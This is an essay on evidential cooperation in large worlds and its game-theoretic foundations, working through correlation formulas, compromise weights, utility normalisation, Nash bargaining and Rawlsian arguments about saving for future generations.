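When two sides have different options, it is hard to say what counts as making the "same" choice. Finnveden suggests treating the choice as one between procedures. Each agent either pursues only its own goals or looks for a joint plan that everyone would expect to gain from, and then does its part. This description fits both sides equally well, so an agent's choice to look for a joint plan and do its part may be good evidence that others will do the same.

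Suppose Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can send Alice any amount. Each has an influence of 0.5 on whether the other follows the plan. Alice gains on average if Bob sends more than $2, and Bob gains on average if he sends less than $2.50, so both should be willing to follow any plan with a payment between those amounts. Finnveden suggests $2.33, which gives each an expected gain of about $0.17, though how to divide gains fairly is a large question in its own right.

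To generalise this, let *l*<sub>A</sub> be what Alice loses by doing her part and *g*<sub>B</sub> what Bob gains from it. Let *l*<sub>B</sub> be what Bob loses by doing his part and *g*<sub>A</sub> what Alice gains. Alice's influence on Bob is *c*<sub>AB</sub>, and Bob's on Alice is *c*<sub>BA</sub>. Bob can scale his part up or down by a factor *k*, which changes his loss and Alice's gain in proportion. The deal is good for both if

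*c*<sub>AB</sub> × *k* × *g*<sub>A</sub> > *l*<sub>A</sub>  and  *c*<sub>BA</sub> × *g*<sub>B</sub> > *k* × *l*<sub>B</sub>

The first condition sets a minimum for *k*, and the second sets a maximum. The minimum is below the maximum exactly when

(*c*<sub>AB</sub> × *c*<sub>BA</sub> × *g*<sub>A</sub> × *g*<sub>B</sub>) / (*l*<sub>A</sub> × *l*<sub>B</sub>) > 1

In the example with $5, this comes to 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 = 1.25, so a deal is possible. The formula divides each agent's gain by that same agent's loss, so nobody has to compare how much a dollar, or anything else, matters to Alice with how much it matters to Bob.

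### Paperclips, staples and large groups

Suppose now that Alice wants only paperclips and lives in a world where a paperclip costs $6 to make and a staple $1. Far away, Bob wants only staples, and in his world each item costs $6. Alice can make six staples for every paperclip she gives up, while Bob can make one paperclip for every staple he gives up. Each has an influence of 0.1 on the other. The formula gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 × 1 = 0.06, which is far too little. Alice would want Bob to make more than ten paperclips for each one she gives up, but Bob would be willing to make fewer than 0.6.

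In a large universe, there may be huge numbers of agents like Alice and like Bob. Finnveden supposes that each paperclip maker has an influence of 0.1 on each staple maker, as before, but 0.2 on each of the other paperclip makers. Likewise, each staple maker has an influence of 0.1 on each paperclip maker and 0.2 on each of the other staple makers. As in Treutlein's model, the main downside for Alice of following the plan is now that other paperclip makers become more likely to follow it too.

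Write *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> for the number of agents in each group, *c*<sub>AA</sub> for a paperclip maker's influence on each other paperclip maker, and *c*<sub>BB</sub> for a staple maker's influence on each other staple maker. The symbols *c*<sub>AB</sub> and *c*<sub>BA</sub> now stand for a member's influence on each member of the other group. The gains and losses are those that follow from one agent's doing its part. The two groups then gain if

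*c*<sub>AB</sub> × *n*<sub>B</sub> × *g*<sub>A</sub> > *c*<sub>AA</sub> × *n*<sub>A</sub> × *l*<sub>A</sub>

*c*<sub>BA</sub> × *n*<sub>A</sub> × *g*<sub>B</sub> > *c*<sub>BB</sub> × *n*<sub>B</sub> × *l*<sub>B</sub>

When we multiply the left-hand sides together and the right-hand sides together, *n*<sub>A</sub> × *n*<sub>B</sub> appears in both products and cancels. If either side can scale its contribution, there is a deal that benefits both groups whenever

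(*c*<sub>AB</sub> × *c*<sub>BA</sub> × *g*<sub>A</sub> × *g*<sub>B</sub>) / (*c*<sub>AA</sub> × *c*<sub>BB</sub> × *l*<sub>A</sub> × *l*<sub>B</sub>) > 1

For paperclips and staples this is 0.06 / (0.2 × 0.2) = 1.5, so the groups can make a deal that Alice and Bob could not make alone. The formula for two lone agents is the special case where *c*<sub>AA</sub> and *c*<sub>BB</sub> are both 1, because an agent's influence on itself is 1 and nobody else shares its values. In a large group, Alice's values lose less relative to what they gain from her decision, because it only weakly influences her fellow paperclip makers.

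The sizes of the groups still affect the terms. If the groups are equally large, each staple maker must produce between two and three paperclips for every paperclip that each of Alice's kind gives up. If there are ten times as many staple makers, the range falls to between 0.2 and 0.3. Each member of the larger group can do less, and both groups still gain. This works only if the agents can make the required contributions.

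In the case where each agent can produce three times as much for the other value system as for its own, but I influence ten times as many agents who share my values, whether a deal is possible depends on why I influence more of them. If each side correlates ten times more strongly with its own members than with the other side's, the formula gives (3 × 3) / (10 × 10) = 0.09, and no terms would make a deal work. If all the correlations are equal and my side is ten times larger, the formula gives 9, and a deal works if each member of the smaller group does between about 3.3 and 30 times as much as each member of mine.

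Scaling all of an agent's influence up or down makes no difference either, because only its relative influence on the different groups matters. If Alice halves her estimate of her influence on both paperclip makers and staple makers, *c*<sub>AB</sub> / *c*<sub>AA</sub> stays the same.

Finnveden expects that ratio to be below one in most cases, since agents tend to be more like those who share their values. An exception could arise if someone who reasons evidentially thinks that few humans do so but many AI systems will. They might then expect to influence the average AI system more than the average human. Those systems would presumably doubt that they had much influence on humans, which would lower the other ratio. Finnveden is fairly convinced that the product of the two ratios is below one in every reasonable situation, but he hasn't worked out what agents would have to believe to guarantee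 it.

For humans, the main question is how much less evidence a choice gives about people with different values than about people who share the chooser's values. In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden considers people whose main goal is to bring about a very good future and people whose main goal is to prevent suffering. The argument for cooperating is nearly the same for both groups, which suggests that a choice by someone in one group is about equally good evidence about both. But a particular decision may be evidence mostly about people who are especially similar, and sharing values may be part of that similarity. Averaging over his uncertainty, Finnveden guesses that his choices are at least 10 percent as much evidence about people with different values as about people who share his.

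If the figure is 10 percent on both sides, the correlations contribute a factor of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. A deal then requires gains that make up a factor of 100, for instance because each side can give the other more than ten units for every unit it loses. Such opportunities may exist, since people can sometimes help a cause they care little about while giving up little themselves. At 1 percent, the gains have to make up a factor of 10,000. Very few opportunities would then qualify, and DiGiovanni would have a good case for doubting that the theory should change what anyone does.

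### What both sides have to know

The formula assumes that every paperclip maker is in the same situation as Alice, with the same costs and the same estimates of influence, and that every staple maker is in the same situation as Bob. It also assumes all this is common knowledge, meaning everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Finnveden is optimistic that cooperation could still work despite a good deal of variation and uncertainty, though fair deals would be harder to find.

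Disagreement about group sizes can prevent a deal. An agent may treat its own existence as evidence that agents like it are common. Suppose the groups are the same size, but each thinks it is twice as large as the other. The paperclip makers will want more than four paperclips from each staple maker for every one they give up, and the staple makers will offer fewer than 1.5. The deal fails, although the costs and correlations are the same as before. Trade in Treutlein's model also depends on how common each type of agent believes the other types to be after taking its own type into account, and differences in these beliefs can reduce the gains from trade.

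Real agents would also have to guess what the others are guessing. Finnveden is unsure whether a human's rough, good-faith attempt at the calculation is evidence that far more capable agents are doing a sophisticated version of it, which they might have changed a great deal on reflection.

It is also unclear whether ECL escapes the loop of mutual prediction that makes acausal trade difficult. Treutlein argues that we can't neatly separate estimating what others will do from making our own choice, because committing to respond to others in a certain way may change what we should expect them to do. For this reason, he sees no principled distinction between ECL and acausal trade. If he is right, Finnveden's rule about whom to help is exact only in an idealised case. Even within Finnveden's framework, someone facing Newcomb's problem would probably want to know whether Omega is a good predictor,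 which is a question about her influence on Omega, not Omega's influence on her.

### When two cooperate at a third's expense

So far, each agent has chosen between following the joint plan and pursuing only its own goals. In practice, some agents may prefer a different plan that leaves others out. Finnveden illustrates this with a game for three players, here called Ivan, Judy and Kim.

Ivan's button takes $1 each from himself and Kim, and gives Judy $3. Judy's takes $1 each from herself and Kim, and gives Ivan $3. Kim's takes $1 from Kim and gives $1 each to Ivan and Judy. They can also transfer money to one another.

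| Who presses | Ivan | Judy | Kim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Ivan and Judy | $2 | $2 | −$2 | $2 |
| All three | $3 | $3 | −$3 | $3 |

The total is highest when all three press, but Kim then needs $3 in compensation to break even. Paying it would leave Ivan and Judy with $1.50 each, less than the $2 each they can get by leaving Kim out, so no division of the total satisfies everyone. Ivan can reason that if he cooperates with Judy at Kim's expense, Judy will probably do the same, and that this is all he wants from her. Finnveden thinks Ivan and Judy are more likely to leave Kim out, unless the three belong to a wider community in which treating people fairly matters.

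Kim might still benefit from cooperating if Ivan and Judy are going to press their buttons whatever Kim does. Pressing would add $1 to the total and could be evidence that the other two will share it, so Kim might lose $1.50 instead of $2. But this requires Kim to compare cooperating with a world in which only Ivan and Judy cooperate. Finnveden's procedure compares it with a world in which nobody cooperates, which Kim would prefer to either of those outcomes. He doesn't know how to write a general procedure that picks the right comparison, or whether Kim's belief would be reasonable.

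Treutlein studies the same difficulty under the name of *coalitional stability*. A compromise is stable if no group of agents could all do better by leaving it. Whether a stable compromise exists depends on how the remaining agents would respond if a group left. If they would go back to pursuing only their own goals, there may be no stable compromise. Kim's game is an example, because Kim would leave any deal that made Kim worse off, and Ivan and Judy would leave any deal that didn't.

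Treutlein also proves that a stable compromise always exists if each agent's utility is a sum of separate contributions from the others, and if any group that leaves must expect the worst the rest could do while still cooperating efficiently among themselves. By that standard, a split in which Ivan and Judy each gain $2.25 and Kim loses $1.50 is stable. Kim would have been better off if nobody had thought of cooperating, and accepts the split only because the other two would do more harm if Kim left.

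## How much should each beneficiary count?

Cooperating agents have to decide how much to count one another's goals. Oesterheld argues that they gain most if they all pursue the same weighted sum of everyone's goals. The *compromise weights* set how much each agent's goals count in that sum.

Suppose two cooperators in similar situations each count their own goals twice as heavily as the other's. Each gets a chance to give up one unit of what she wants so that the other gets 1.5 units. Both refuse, because 1.5 units at half weight count for only 0.75, and so each misses a gain of half a unit. If they had counted all goals equally, both would have accepted. They will turn down some trades like this however slightly each prefers her own goals.

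Treutlein proves a version of the claim that unequal treatment always wastes something, for which Oesterheld has no general proof. Treutlein assumes that each agent's utility is a sum of separate contributions from all the agents, and that everyone can shift effort smoothly from one goal to another. An agent who counts her own goals double will help another agent until giving him two more units would mean giving up one of her own. If he does the same, each could give up one more unit and get two back. Such opportunities disappear only when both maximise the same sum.

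This shows what would be best for the cooperators as a group, but a single agent has reason to adopt equal weights only if her choice is very good evidence about the others' choices. Oesterheld often assumes perfect correlation. If an agent's influence on the other agent is only 0.8, giving up one unit so that he gets 1.1 brings her back 0.88 on average, so she loses overall.

Under equal weights, opposed goals with equal support cancel out. Oesterheld quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who suggested that charities for and against gun control could each redirect some of their spending to a cause they both support.

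When utilities are sums of separate contributions, each agent can maximise the shared goal in her own part of the universe without knowing what the others are doing. This doesn't work for a goal such as having a certain theorem proved at least once, anywhere, because a second proof adds nothing. Agents who share a goal may also not know which of them should act. In a puzzle that Oesterheld adapts from Hofstadter, twenty people may each send a telegram, and if exactly five do, those five get $1 billion each. All twenty want exactly five telegrams to be sent, but if they reason alike and can't communicate, the best they can do is for each to send one with probability ¼, which succeeds about 20 percent of the time.

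### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that a compromise has to be a weighted sum of the agents' utilities if three conditions hold. First, each agent's preferences between risky prospects follow expected utility theory. Second, the compromise's ranking of prospects does too. Third, if everyone likes one prospect at least as much as another, the compromise ranks it at least as high. Following expected utility theory roughly means that an agent can compare any two prospects, that her preferences never run in a circle, that mixing the same chance of a third prospect into both doesn't reverse her preference, and that no outcome is so good or bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, but several later proofs establish the result.

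Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain where the addition comes from. Ann wants an apple, Bob wants a strawberry, and neither wants a coconut. In one lottery, a coin toss decides whether they both get the fruit they want or both get coconuts. In another, the coin decides which of them gets the fruit he or she wants, while the other gets a coconut. Each has an even chance either way, so neither minds which lottery they play, and the compromise must rank the two lotteries equally. If V is the value of an outcome according to the compromise, and two coconuts have value zero, then

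½ × V(both get their fruit) = ½ × V(only Ann does) + ½ × V(only Bob does)

Doubling both sides shows that the value of satisfying both people is the value of satisfying Ann plus the value of satisfying Bob.

An egalitarian might reject this, preferring the lottery in which Ann and Bob always fare alike. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite several philosophers who accept unanimous preferences when outcomes are certain but not when they are risky. This is a serious objection to Harsanyi's theorem as a basis for ethics, but it matters less for agents who join a compromise only for what they expect to gain.

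The theorem also requires everyone to use the same probabilities, as *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 90 percent chance of rain tomorrow and Bob thinks there is a 10 percent chance. They could bet $10 on it, each paying a $1 fee. Each expects to gain $7, but together they are certain to lose $2. A compromise that counts their dollars equally must reject a bet that both of them want. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) cites Philippe Mongin's proofs from the 1990s that this conflict is general. Distant civilisations may well disagree about probabilities, so the requirement is a limitation here.

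Even where Harsanyi's conditions hold, they do not determine the weights. Oesterheld notes that an agent could satisfy them while giving zero weight to everyone's goals but her own.

### Utilities have no common scale

Expected utility theory measures how strongly an agent prefers something by the gambles she would accept to get it. If Ann is only just willing to swap a strawberry for a 30 percent chance of a banana and a 70 percent chance of a coconut, then strawberries are 30 percent of the way up her scale from coconuts to bananas. This fixes the proportions of the scale but not its unit, because multiplying all her utilities by 100 would not change any of her choices.

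Comparing how much a choice matters to different people is hard. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who is choosing between coffee and tea, and Bob, who is choosing between beer and vodka. If we know only their preferences, the claim that Alice's choice matters twice as much to her as Bob's does to him has no meaning.

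Harsanyi proposed counting everyone equally, and supported this by imagining someone who does not yet know which of the people affected she will be. But equal weights mean nothing until someone has chosen the units for measuring each person's utility, as *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) also stresses. Suppose one agent's utility is 2*s* + *v*, where *s* and *v* are the amounts of strawberry and vanilla cake she gets, and another's is *s* + 2*v*. Maximising the sum gives the first agent all the strawberry cake and the second all the vanilla. If we instead write the first agent's utility as 200*s* + 100*v*, which describes the same preferences, she gets all the cake.

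*Range normalisation* sets each agent's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. Oesterheld complained that nobody had given a rigorous reason to use it in a compromise. Peitler and Schlag have since given one for a social planner, starting from an example by the economist David Pearce. Under one plan, four children get 1,001 toys each and a fifth dies of an illness. Under another, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Four of the five prefer the plan with more toys. But if the planner also considers outcomes in which one of the other children dies, a single toy is a tiny part of what each of the four could gain or lose, while the fifth child could lose almost everything.

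Peitler and Schlag assume that the planner follows expected utility theory, respects unanimous preferences and treats people alike. They also assume that an extra option can affect how she ranks the others only if it is better or worse for someone than all of them. Given enough possible options, she must then add up range-normalised utilities.

Without a planner to impose a ranking, distant civilisations cooperate only if they choose to. Oesterheld's main objection to range normalisation is that it gives some agents a reason to refuse. If a millionaire and a beggar want different things and their goals count equally, the millionaire spends half her money on the beggar's goals and gets very little back.

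Agents with equal resources can lose too. Oesterheld imagines one agent who cares mostly about a state of the world that is hardly ever attainable, and another who divides outcomes into good and bad. Suppose a coin toss picks one of them to make a decision that can help either agent but not both. There is a 1 percent chance that the decision could bring about the rare state, which is worth 1 to the first agent. Otherwise it could give the first agent at most 0.02. It could always give the second agent 0.5.

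| | Agent who wants the rare state | Agent who wants good outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides for himself | 0.0149 | 0.25 |
| Both maximise the range-normalised sum | 0.01 | 0.495 |

Under the compromise, the agent with the rare goal gets his way only when the state is attainable. His expected gain is about a third lower than it would be on his own, while the other agent's nearly doubles.

*Variance normalisation* rescales agents' utilities so that everyone's utility typically varies by the same amount from one outcome to another. It therefore gives extra weight to values that are usually hard to benefit. MacAskill and colleagues argue that it comes closest to giving everyone an equal say. But an agent with an equal say can still lose, as Treutlein shows with a game in which two players can each stick to their own best action or switch.

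| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither switches | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only player 1 switches | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Only player 2 switches | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| Both switch | −4 | 2 | −2 |

If the four outcomes are equally likely, the two players' utilities already have the same variance, so they need no rescaling. The sum is highest when only player 1 switches, which leaves player 1 worse off than without a compromise. No outcome gives player 1 more than 0, so no method could have produced a deal worthwhile for player 1. The game shows that variance normalisation can require sacrifices from an agent with no reason to join, but not that it fails when everyone could gain.

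Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that people who are unsure which moral theory is right, and who use variance normalisation to weigh the theories, can be led through a series of choices that every one of those theories ranks below the opposite choices. Armstrong reports in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that he, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord looked for a principled way to normalise each agent's utility separately, and that none clearly stood out.

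Oesterheld prefers to choose the weights so that everyone expects the same gain from the compromise. This rule also needs a common scale for comparing gains, but a mistake about the scale only divides the gains unevenly, and everyone still has a reason to join. The baseline for measuring gains is less clear. It could be the outcome if nobody cooperates or the outcome if only this agent drops out. Oesterheld also thinks value systems should get more if they contribute more resources. Otherwise, someone whose values already have many supporters in the compromise might gain nothing by joining.

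In some cases, no weights give everyone a gain. Oesterheld describes three players who know what cake each of them has.

| | Has | Value of a strawberry cake | Value of a vanilla cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | 1 | 2 |
| Player 2 | 3 vanilla | 4 | 1 |
| Player 3 | 1 strawberry | 1 | 1 |

They could all gain by trading. For example, player 1 could end up with one strawberry and two vanilla cakes, player 2 with one strawberry and player 3 with two vanilla. But maximising a weighted sum gives all the cake of each flavour to whoever has the highest weighted value for it. With two flavours and three players, someone gets nothing unless two players' weighted values are exactly tied, and then the sum doesn't determine who gets the cake.

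### Fixing the weights before or after you know

An agent's expected gain depends on what it knows, so weights that equalise gains today may not do so tomorrow. Oesterheld illustrates this with a remote-controlled cake maker. Two agents, here called Sara and Victor, learn that tomorrow they will share control of the machine, which makes only one flavour of cake, but they don't yet know which flavour. Sara likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and Victor likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. Each will be able to press one of two buttons. The first sends one unit of cake to the person who presses it, and the second sends 1.2 units to the other person. They can't communicate, but they reason in exactly the same way about such problems.

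Before Sara and Victor know the flavour, their situations mirror each other, so it is natural to count their utilities equally. Suppose each person values a unit of their favourite flavour at 2 and a unit of the other at 1. If the machine makes vanilla, Victor's favourite, Sara adds 1 to the sum of their utilities by keeping her unit and 2.4 by giving it up to send Victor 1.2 units. Victor adds 2 by keeping his unit and only 1.2 by sending Sara 1.2 units. So Sara should send her cake and Victor should keep his, which leaves Victor with 2.2 units, worth 4.4 to him, and Sara with nothing.

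They could instead choose new weights after learning the flavour. Oesterheld suggests that it would be natural to count Sara's utility double, which makes a unit of vanilla equally valuable whoever eats it. Since sending produces 20 percent more cake, each sends 1.2 units to the other. Oesterheld does not calculate the averages, but if both flavours are equally likely, they are as follows.

| | Agent whose favourite it is | Other agent | Average |
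|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Weights set after the flavour is known | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Weights set before the flavour is known | 4.4 | 0 | 2.2 |

Before they know the flavour, both would choose to fix the weights immediately. Each compares only how much they themselves would enjoy different flavours, so nobody has to compare Sara's enjoyment with Victor's. But whoever is unlucky gets nothing, when they could have kept a cake worth 1. An unlucky agent will give up the cake only if it bound itself in advance or is updateless.

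CLR's second commentary on Oesterheld's idea, written by Lukas Gloor, gives a more familiar example. Two brothers are sharing a pizza. Normally an equal split would be fair, but one of them is much hungrier and likes pizza more. If they had made an agreement before they knew which of them would be hungrier, they would have wanted the hungrier one to get more, since he gains more from an extra slice than the other loses. An updateless brother would act as though they had made that agreement.

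Gloor warns that this part of the commentary is probably confused in places, and he is sceptical about applying the idea to distant cooperators. Even someone who has thought little about it probably has some idea whether her values would do well under such an agreement. If she commits because she expects to win, she can't assume that agents who expect to lose will commit too. Such small differences might break the correlation that the cooperation depends on.

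The cake maker example shows how this could happen. Let *q* be the probability an agent assigns to the machine making that agent's favourite flavour. Fixing equal weights in advance is worth 4.4*q* to the agent, and setting them afterwards is worth 1.2 + 1.2*q*, so fixing them in advance is better only if *q* is above 37.5 percent. If Sara and Victor both think there is a 70 percent chance of vanilla, Victor will want to fix equal weights immediately, while Sara will want to wait. They could agree in advance on weights that favour Sara, but they would have to work out those weights without communicating.

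Oesterheld doubts that the weights would shift much in a very large universe, once cooperators have taken a few basic facts into account. You would need to know what decisions agents face across the universe, and how those decisions affect different value systems, to know that a compromise is bad for your values. Learning that it is bad for you here is little evidence about the rest of the universe. If there were thousands of cake makers and Sara cared about strawberry cake everywhere, discovering that the nearest one makes vanilla would hardly change what she expected overall.

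This is a good answer to worries about local luck. It is less convincing about differences that apply everywhere, such as how common a value system is or how easy it is to benefit, because people can at least roughly guess these. Oesterheld himself thinks that information that would shift the weights is potentially harmful, and that cooperators should become updateless before they encounter it. How far back they should pretend not to know such things is a separate dispute. For the meantime, Gloor suggests a modest commitment to act as if you had already committed if you later conclude that you should have.

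### Treutlein's bargaining model

Treutlein chooses an outcome and derives the weights from it, rather than choosing weights first and seeing who gains. He models ECL as a bargaining problem, even though nobody bargains. The problem consists of the outcomes the agents could bring about together and a *disagreement point*, which is what each agent gets without a deal. If a few simple principles pick out one outcome, similar agents elsewhere may well find it too, so aiming for it is evidence that they are also aiming for it.

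He thinks the best candidate is the *Nash bargaining solution*, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. Among the outcomes that leave nobody worse off than the disagreement point, it is the one with the largest product of gains over that point. The choice of units makes no difference, because multiplying one agent's utility by 100 multiplies every product by 100.

In one of Treutlein's examples, Alice has ten units of a resource and Bob has five. Each unit spent on Alice's goals is worth 1 to her. If either of them spends *x* units on Bob's goals, Bob gets √(2*x*) from it, so the first units each spends help him most. If they each pursue their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob about 3.2. Under the Nash solution, each spends about 1.85 units on Bob's goals and the rest on Alice's, which gives Alice about 11.3 and Bob about 3.8. Both are then maximising the same weighted sum, in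 which Bob's utility counts about 1.9 times as much as Alice's, a weight that follows from the Nash solution and doesn't have to be chosen separately.

The main alternative to the Nash solution is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each agent the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. Treutlein thinks this is unfair to goals that several agents share. Suppose three agents are dividing one unit of gains, and two of them share a goal. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives half to each goal, while the Nash solution gives two thirds to the goal with two supporters.

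Alice and Bob know all about each other, but distant cooperators don't. Treutlein's full model therefore has a large number of players, each representing a civilisation cut off from the others. Every player has a *type*, which covers its values and what it is able to do for other types. They all start with the same prior over types, and each then updates on learning its own. A compromise assigns an action to every type, and the solution is the compromise that maximises

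Π<sub>t</sub> (x<sub>t</sub> − d<sub>t</sub>)<sup>p(t)</sup>

Here x<sub>t</sub> is what a player of type t expects from the compromise, d<sub>t</sub> is what it expects without one, p(t) is the prior probability of that type, and Π<sub>t</sub> is the product over all types. The exponents give more influence to common types and ensure that relabelling one type as two identical ones changes nothing.

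The model is only partly updateless. The exponents come from the prior, but each type judges its gains after learning its own values, and Treutlein requires those gains to be positive. He argues that even an updateless agent has *some* prior beliefs and will refuse a deal that is bad according to them. In the cake maker example, both agents expect to gain from setting the weights in advance if they judge before learning the flavour, but the unlucky one does not if it judges afterwards.

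### When is a compromise worth having?

Trade is usually possible when each agent has been concentrating on its own goals, because its last bit of effort achieves very little. If utility is the square root of the resources spent, an agent that diverts 1 percent of its resources to another agent's goals loses only about 0.5 percent of its own utility. The other agent gets a tenth of the utility it would get from all of the first agent's resources.

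The agents' total gain depends on how likely each thinks it is that others have different values. Treutlein considers a case with two types that start with equal resources and equal prior probability. His formulas give the following gains over not cooperating. The last column is for a billion units of resources, where one unit gives zero utility.

| Chance that another player shares my values | Gain if utility is the square root of resources | Gain if utility is the logarithm of resources |
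|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 75% | 5% | 30% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 9% |

The percentages in different columns aren't directly comparable, because they depend on where zero is on each scale. But the gains fall much faster in the square-root case. Armstrong calls this a "double decrease". If I think fewer agents have the other side's values, I expect less help from them. They also expect less from agents like me, so under the compromise each of us does less for the other. At 75 percent, each type works for its own values as if they counted three times as much as the other's, even though both maximise the same sum of expected utilities. With logarithmic returns, the first few resources spent on a goal do so much good that a small share is still valuable.

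In the model, doubting that others reason as I do has the same effect as doubting that they exist. An agent that is fairly sure most of its correlated counterparts share its values should therefore expect to gain little from a compromise, unless returns diminish very steeply.

Treutlein also proves that consistent beliefs can support any outcome that is at least as good for every type as pursuing its own goals. Each agent can coherently think that others will do their part if it does, and that doing its part is therefore best. So evidential reasoning permits the Nash solution, but it also permits many other outcomes, and the case for expecting distant agents to choose the Nash solution still depends on its seeming the obvious choice to them. The model also assumes that everyone shares a prior and knows how the whole situation is set up, which Treutlein considers unrealistic for humans.

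### Would a subgroup do better alone?

The Nash solution depends on what would happen without a deal, which can be defined in more than one way. The natural choice is that everyone pursues their own goals, but Nash later proposed letting the players choose threats instead. Treutlein gives an example in which two players get 3 each if they pursue their own goals. If threats count, one player can threaten to do the other great harm while losing little himself, and the Nash solution then gives him 4.75 and her 2.5, which is less than she would get if nobody cooperated. Treutlein doubts that threats should matter in ECL, since nobody is in a position to make one explicitly.

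Even without threats, some agents may prefer to make a smaller deal among themselves. In Kim's game, every deal that leaves nobody worse off gives two of the players a reason to break away. The Nash solution can also be unstable even when a stable deal exists. Treutlein gives an example with three players, who each get a payoff of 3 alone. Players 1 and 2 can help each other and can also help player 3 a lot, but player 3 can do very little for them.

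| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Players 1 and 2 cooperate without player 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.33 |
| Nash solution | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.67 | 4.78 |
| Players 1 and 2 help player 3 as much as they can | 4 | 4 | 7 | 5 |

The Nash solution gives the most to the player who contributes nothing. Players 1 and 2 would each get more by leaving player 3 out, and no group could then make all its members better off. Treutlein counts this against the Nash solution, at least when the disagreement point is everyone pursuing their own goals. He suggests a different disagreement point that would make the outcome stable, in which each player is assigned the most it could get alone if the others formed whichever efficient groups were worst for it.

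Requiring stability brings back something close to Gauthier's boundary, since player 3 now gets only what it could have had alone. Whether players 1 and 2 should accept that depends on what they know when they choose. If each of the three had an equal chance of being in any position, and cared equally about its payoff in each, leaving player 3 out would be worth 4.33 on average, and helping player 3 as much as possible would be worth 5. Agents who choose a policy before they know their positions would therefore help player 3 as much as possible, even though it can do the least for them. Players 1 and 2 would want to break away only after learning their positions.

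## Does the reasoning extend to future generations?

People alive today can make life better or worse for people born in three hundred years, who can do nothing for them in return. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* notes that this lack of direct reciprocity can make justice seem not to apply between people whose lives never overlap. Generations resemble the donation ladder, in which each player can give only to those further down. But an early generation also affects which people are born later, and whether anyone is born at all.

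Philosophers often treat this as a question about how much of its output a generation should save for its successors. Utilitarian answers can be very demanding. Mogensen's talk *The good news about just saving* cites a model by the economist Kenneth Arrow in which giving every generation's welfare equal weight requires people to save at least two thirds of their output. Arrow thought this an unacceptable strain. The political philosopher John Rawls hoped to show that justice requires less, and that a generation needs to save only until society can afford secure and just institutions.

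### The veil of ignorance

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asks which principles people would choose for their society from behind a *veil of ignorance*, an imagined standpoint from which nobody knows who they are. The choosers, whom he calls the parties, each want as much as possible for themselves and take no interest in one another. But a party doesn't know her class, talents or beliefs. She may turn out to be poor, so she has a selfish reason to reject rules that neglect the poor. Unlike Gauthier's bargainers, who know what they own, Rawls's parties can't ignore people with nothing to offer. The parties also assume full compliance, meaning that everyone will follow the principles they choose.

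It is hard to say who the parties are once future people are involved. Rawls thought that an assembly of everyone who will ever live would stretch the imagination too far. *Justice and Future Generations* calls the line he drew somewhat arbitrary, since an assembly of everyone now living is a fantasy too. A deeper difficulty is that economic policy affects when people have children and with whom, and so, over time, who is born. Members of the assembly would therefore be voting on whether some of them had ever existed. Adding people who might never exist would give a vote to people the principles will never govern, and they would have to compare living with never having lived, which may make no sense.

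Rawls instead supposed that the parties all belong to one generation and know this, but don't know which generation it is. This gives them no selfish reason to save. Whether they inherit 100 units of wealth or 50, investing 20 for their successors leaves them 20 units worse off, and they can't change what they inherited. This is the dominance argument for defecting, applied to ancestors. Rawls first answered this by letting the parties care about their descendants, as if each represented a family line. Many readers thought he had added this concern only to get the result he wanted.

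### English's repair

English (1977), in *Justice between generations*, argued that the parties could be selfish and still save. Full compliance covers every generation, so parties who choose a savings principle can assume that their ancestors followed it too. Rawls later adopted a version of this idea in *Political Liberalism* (1993), where he asks the parties for a principle that they would follow themselves and would want all earlier generations to have followed.

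Gustafsson and Mogensen (2025), in *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance*, object that this requirement looks ad hoc. They add that the objection might not have worried Rawls, who admitted to designing the parties' situation to get the answer he wanted.

The meaning of "want" is also unclear here. If the parties ask which principle they would *most* like their ancestors to have followed, they will choose a punishingly high rate of saving. If they are glad to be alive, they may want their ancestors to have saved in the way that led to their own births. Whatever pattern of saving actually happened would then count as just, which is absurd.

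In 2009 the philosopher Daniel Attas tried to derive the requirement from a rule already in Rawls's theory, that a principle must be one everybody could reasonably follow. But Mogensen points out that a principle of saving nothing passes that test, because selfish people would have reason to follow it whatever other generations did.

### The first generation works out who it is

Gustafsson and Mogensen think English's repair leaves a more serious problem, which they illustrate with Case One. The first generation can either consume everything and leave no descendants, or save and bring into existence a second generation that will live much better than the first ever could. Suppose the welfare levels are as follows.

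| Principle | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|
| Save nothing | 5 | never exists |
| Save | 1 | 13 |

The parties don't know which generation they belong to, but they believe that their choice causes one of these principles to govern society. They can therefore reason that the second generation will exist only if they choose to save. Their own existence can't depend on their choice, because they already exist when they make it. So they must be the first generation, and they choose 5 over 1. English's requirement doesn't prevent this choice, since there is no earlier generation that they could want to have saved.

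Gustafsson and Mogensen argue against forbidding the parties to consider any principle that reveals who they are. The veil, they say, is only meant to hide what distinguishes a party from other people. If the parties choose to save nothing, nobody else will ever live, so "I am in the first generation" is true of everyone and gives no one an advantage.

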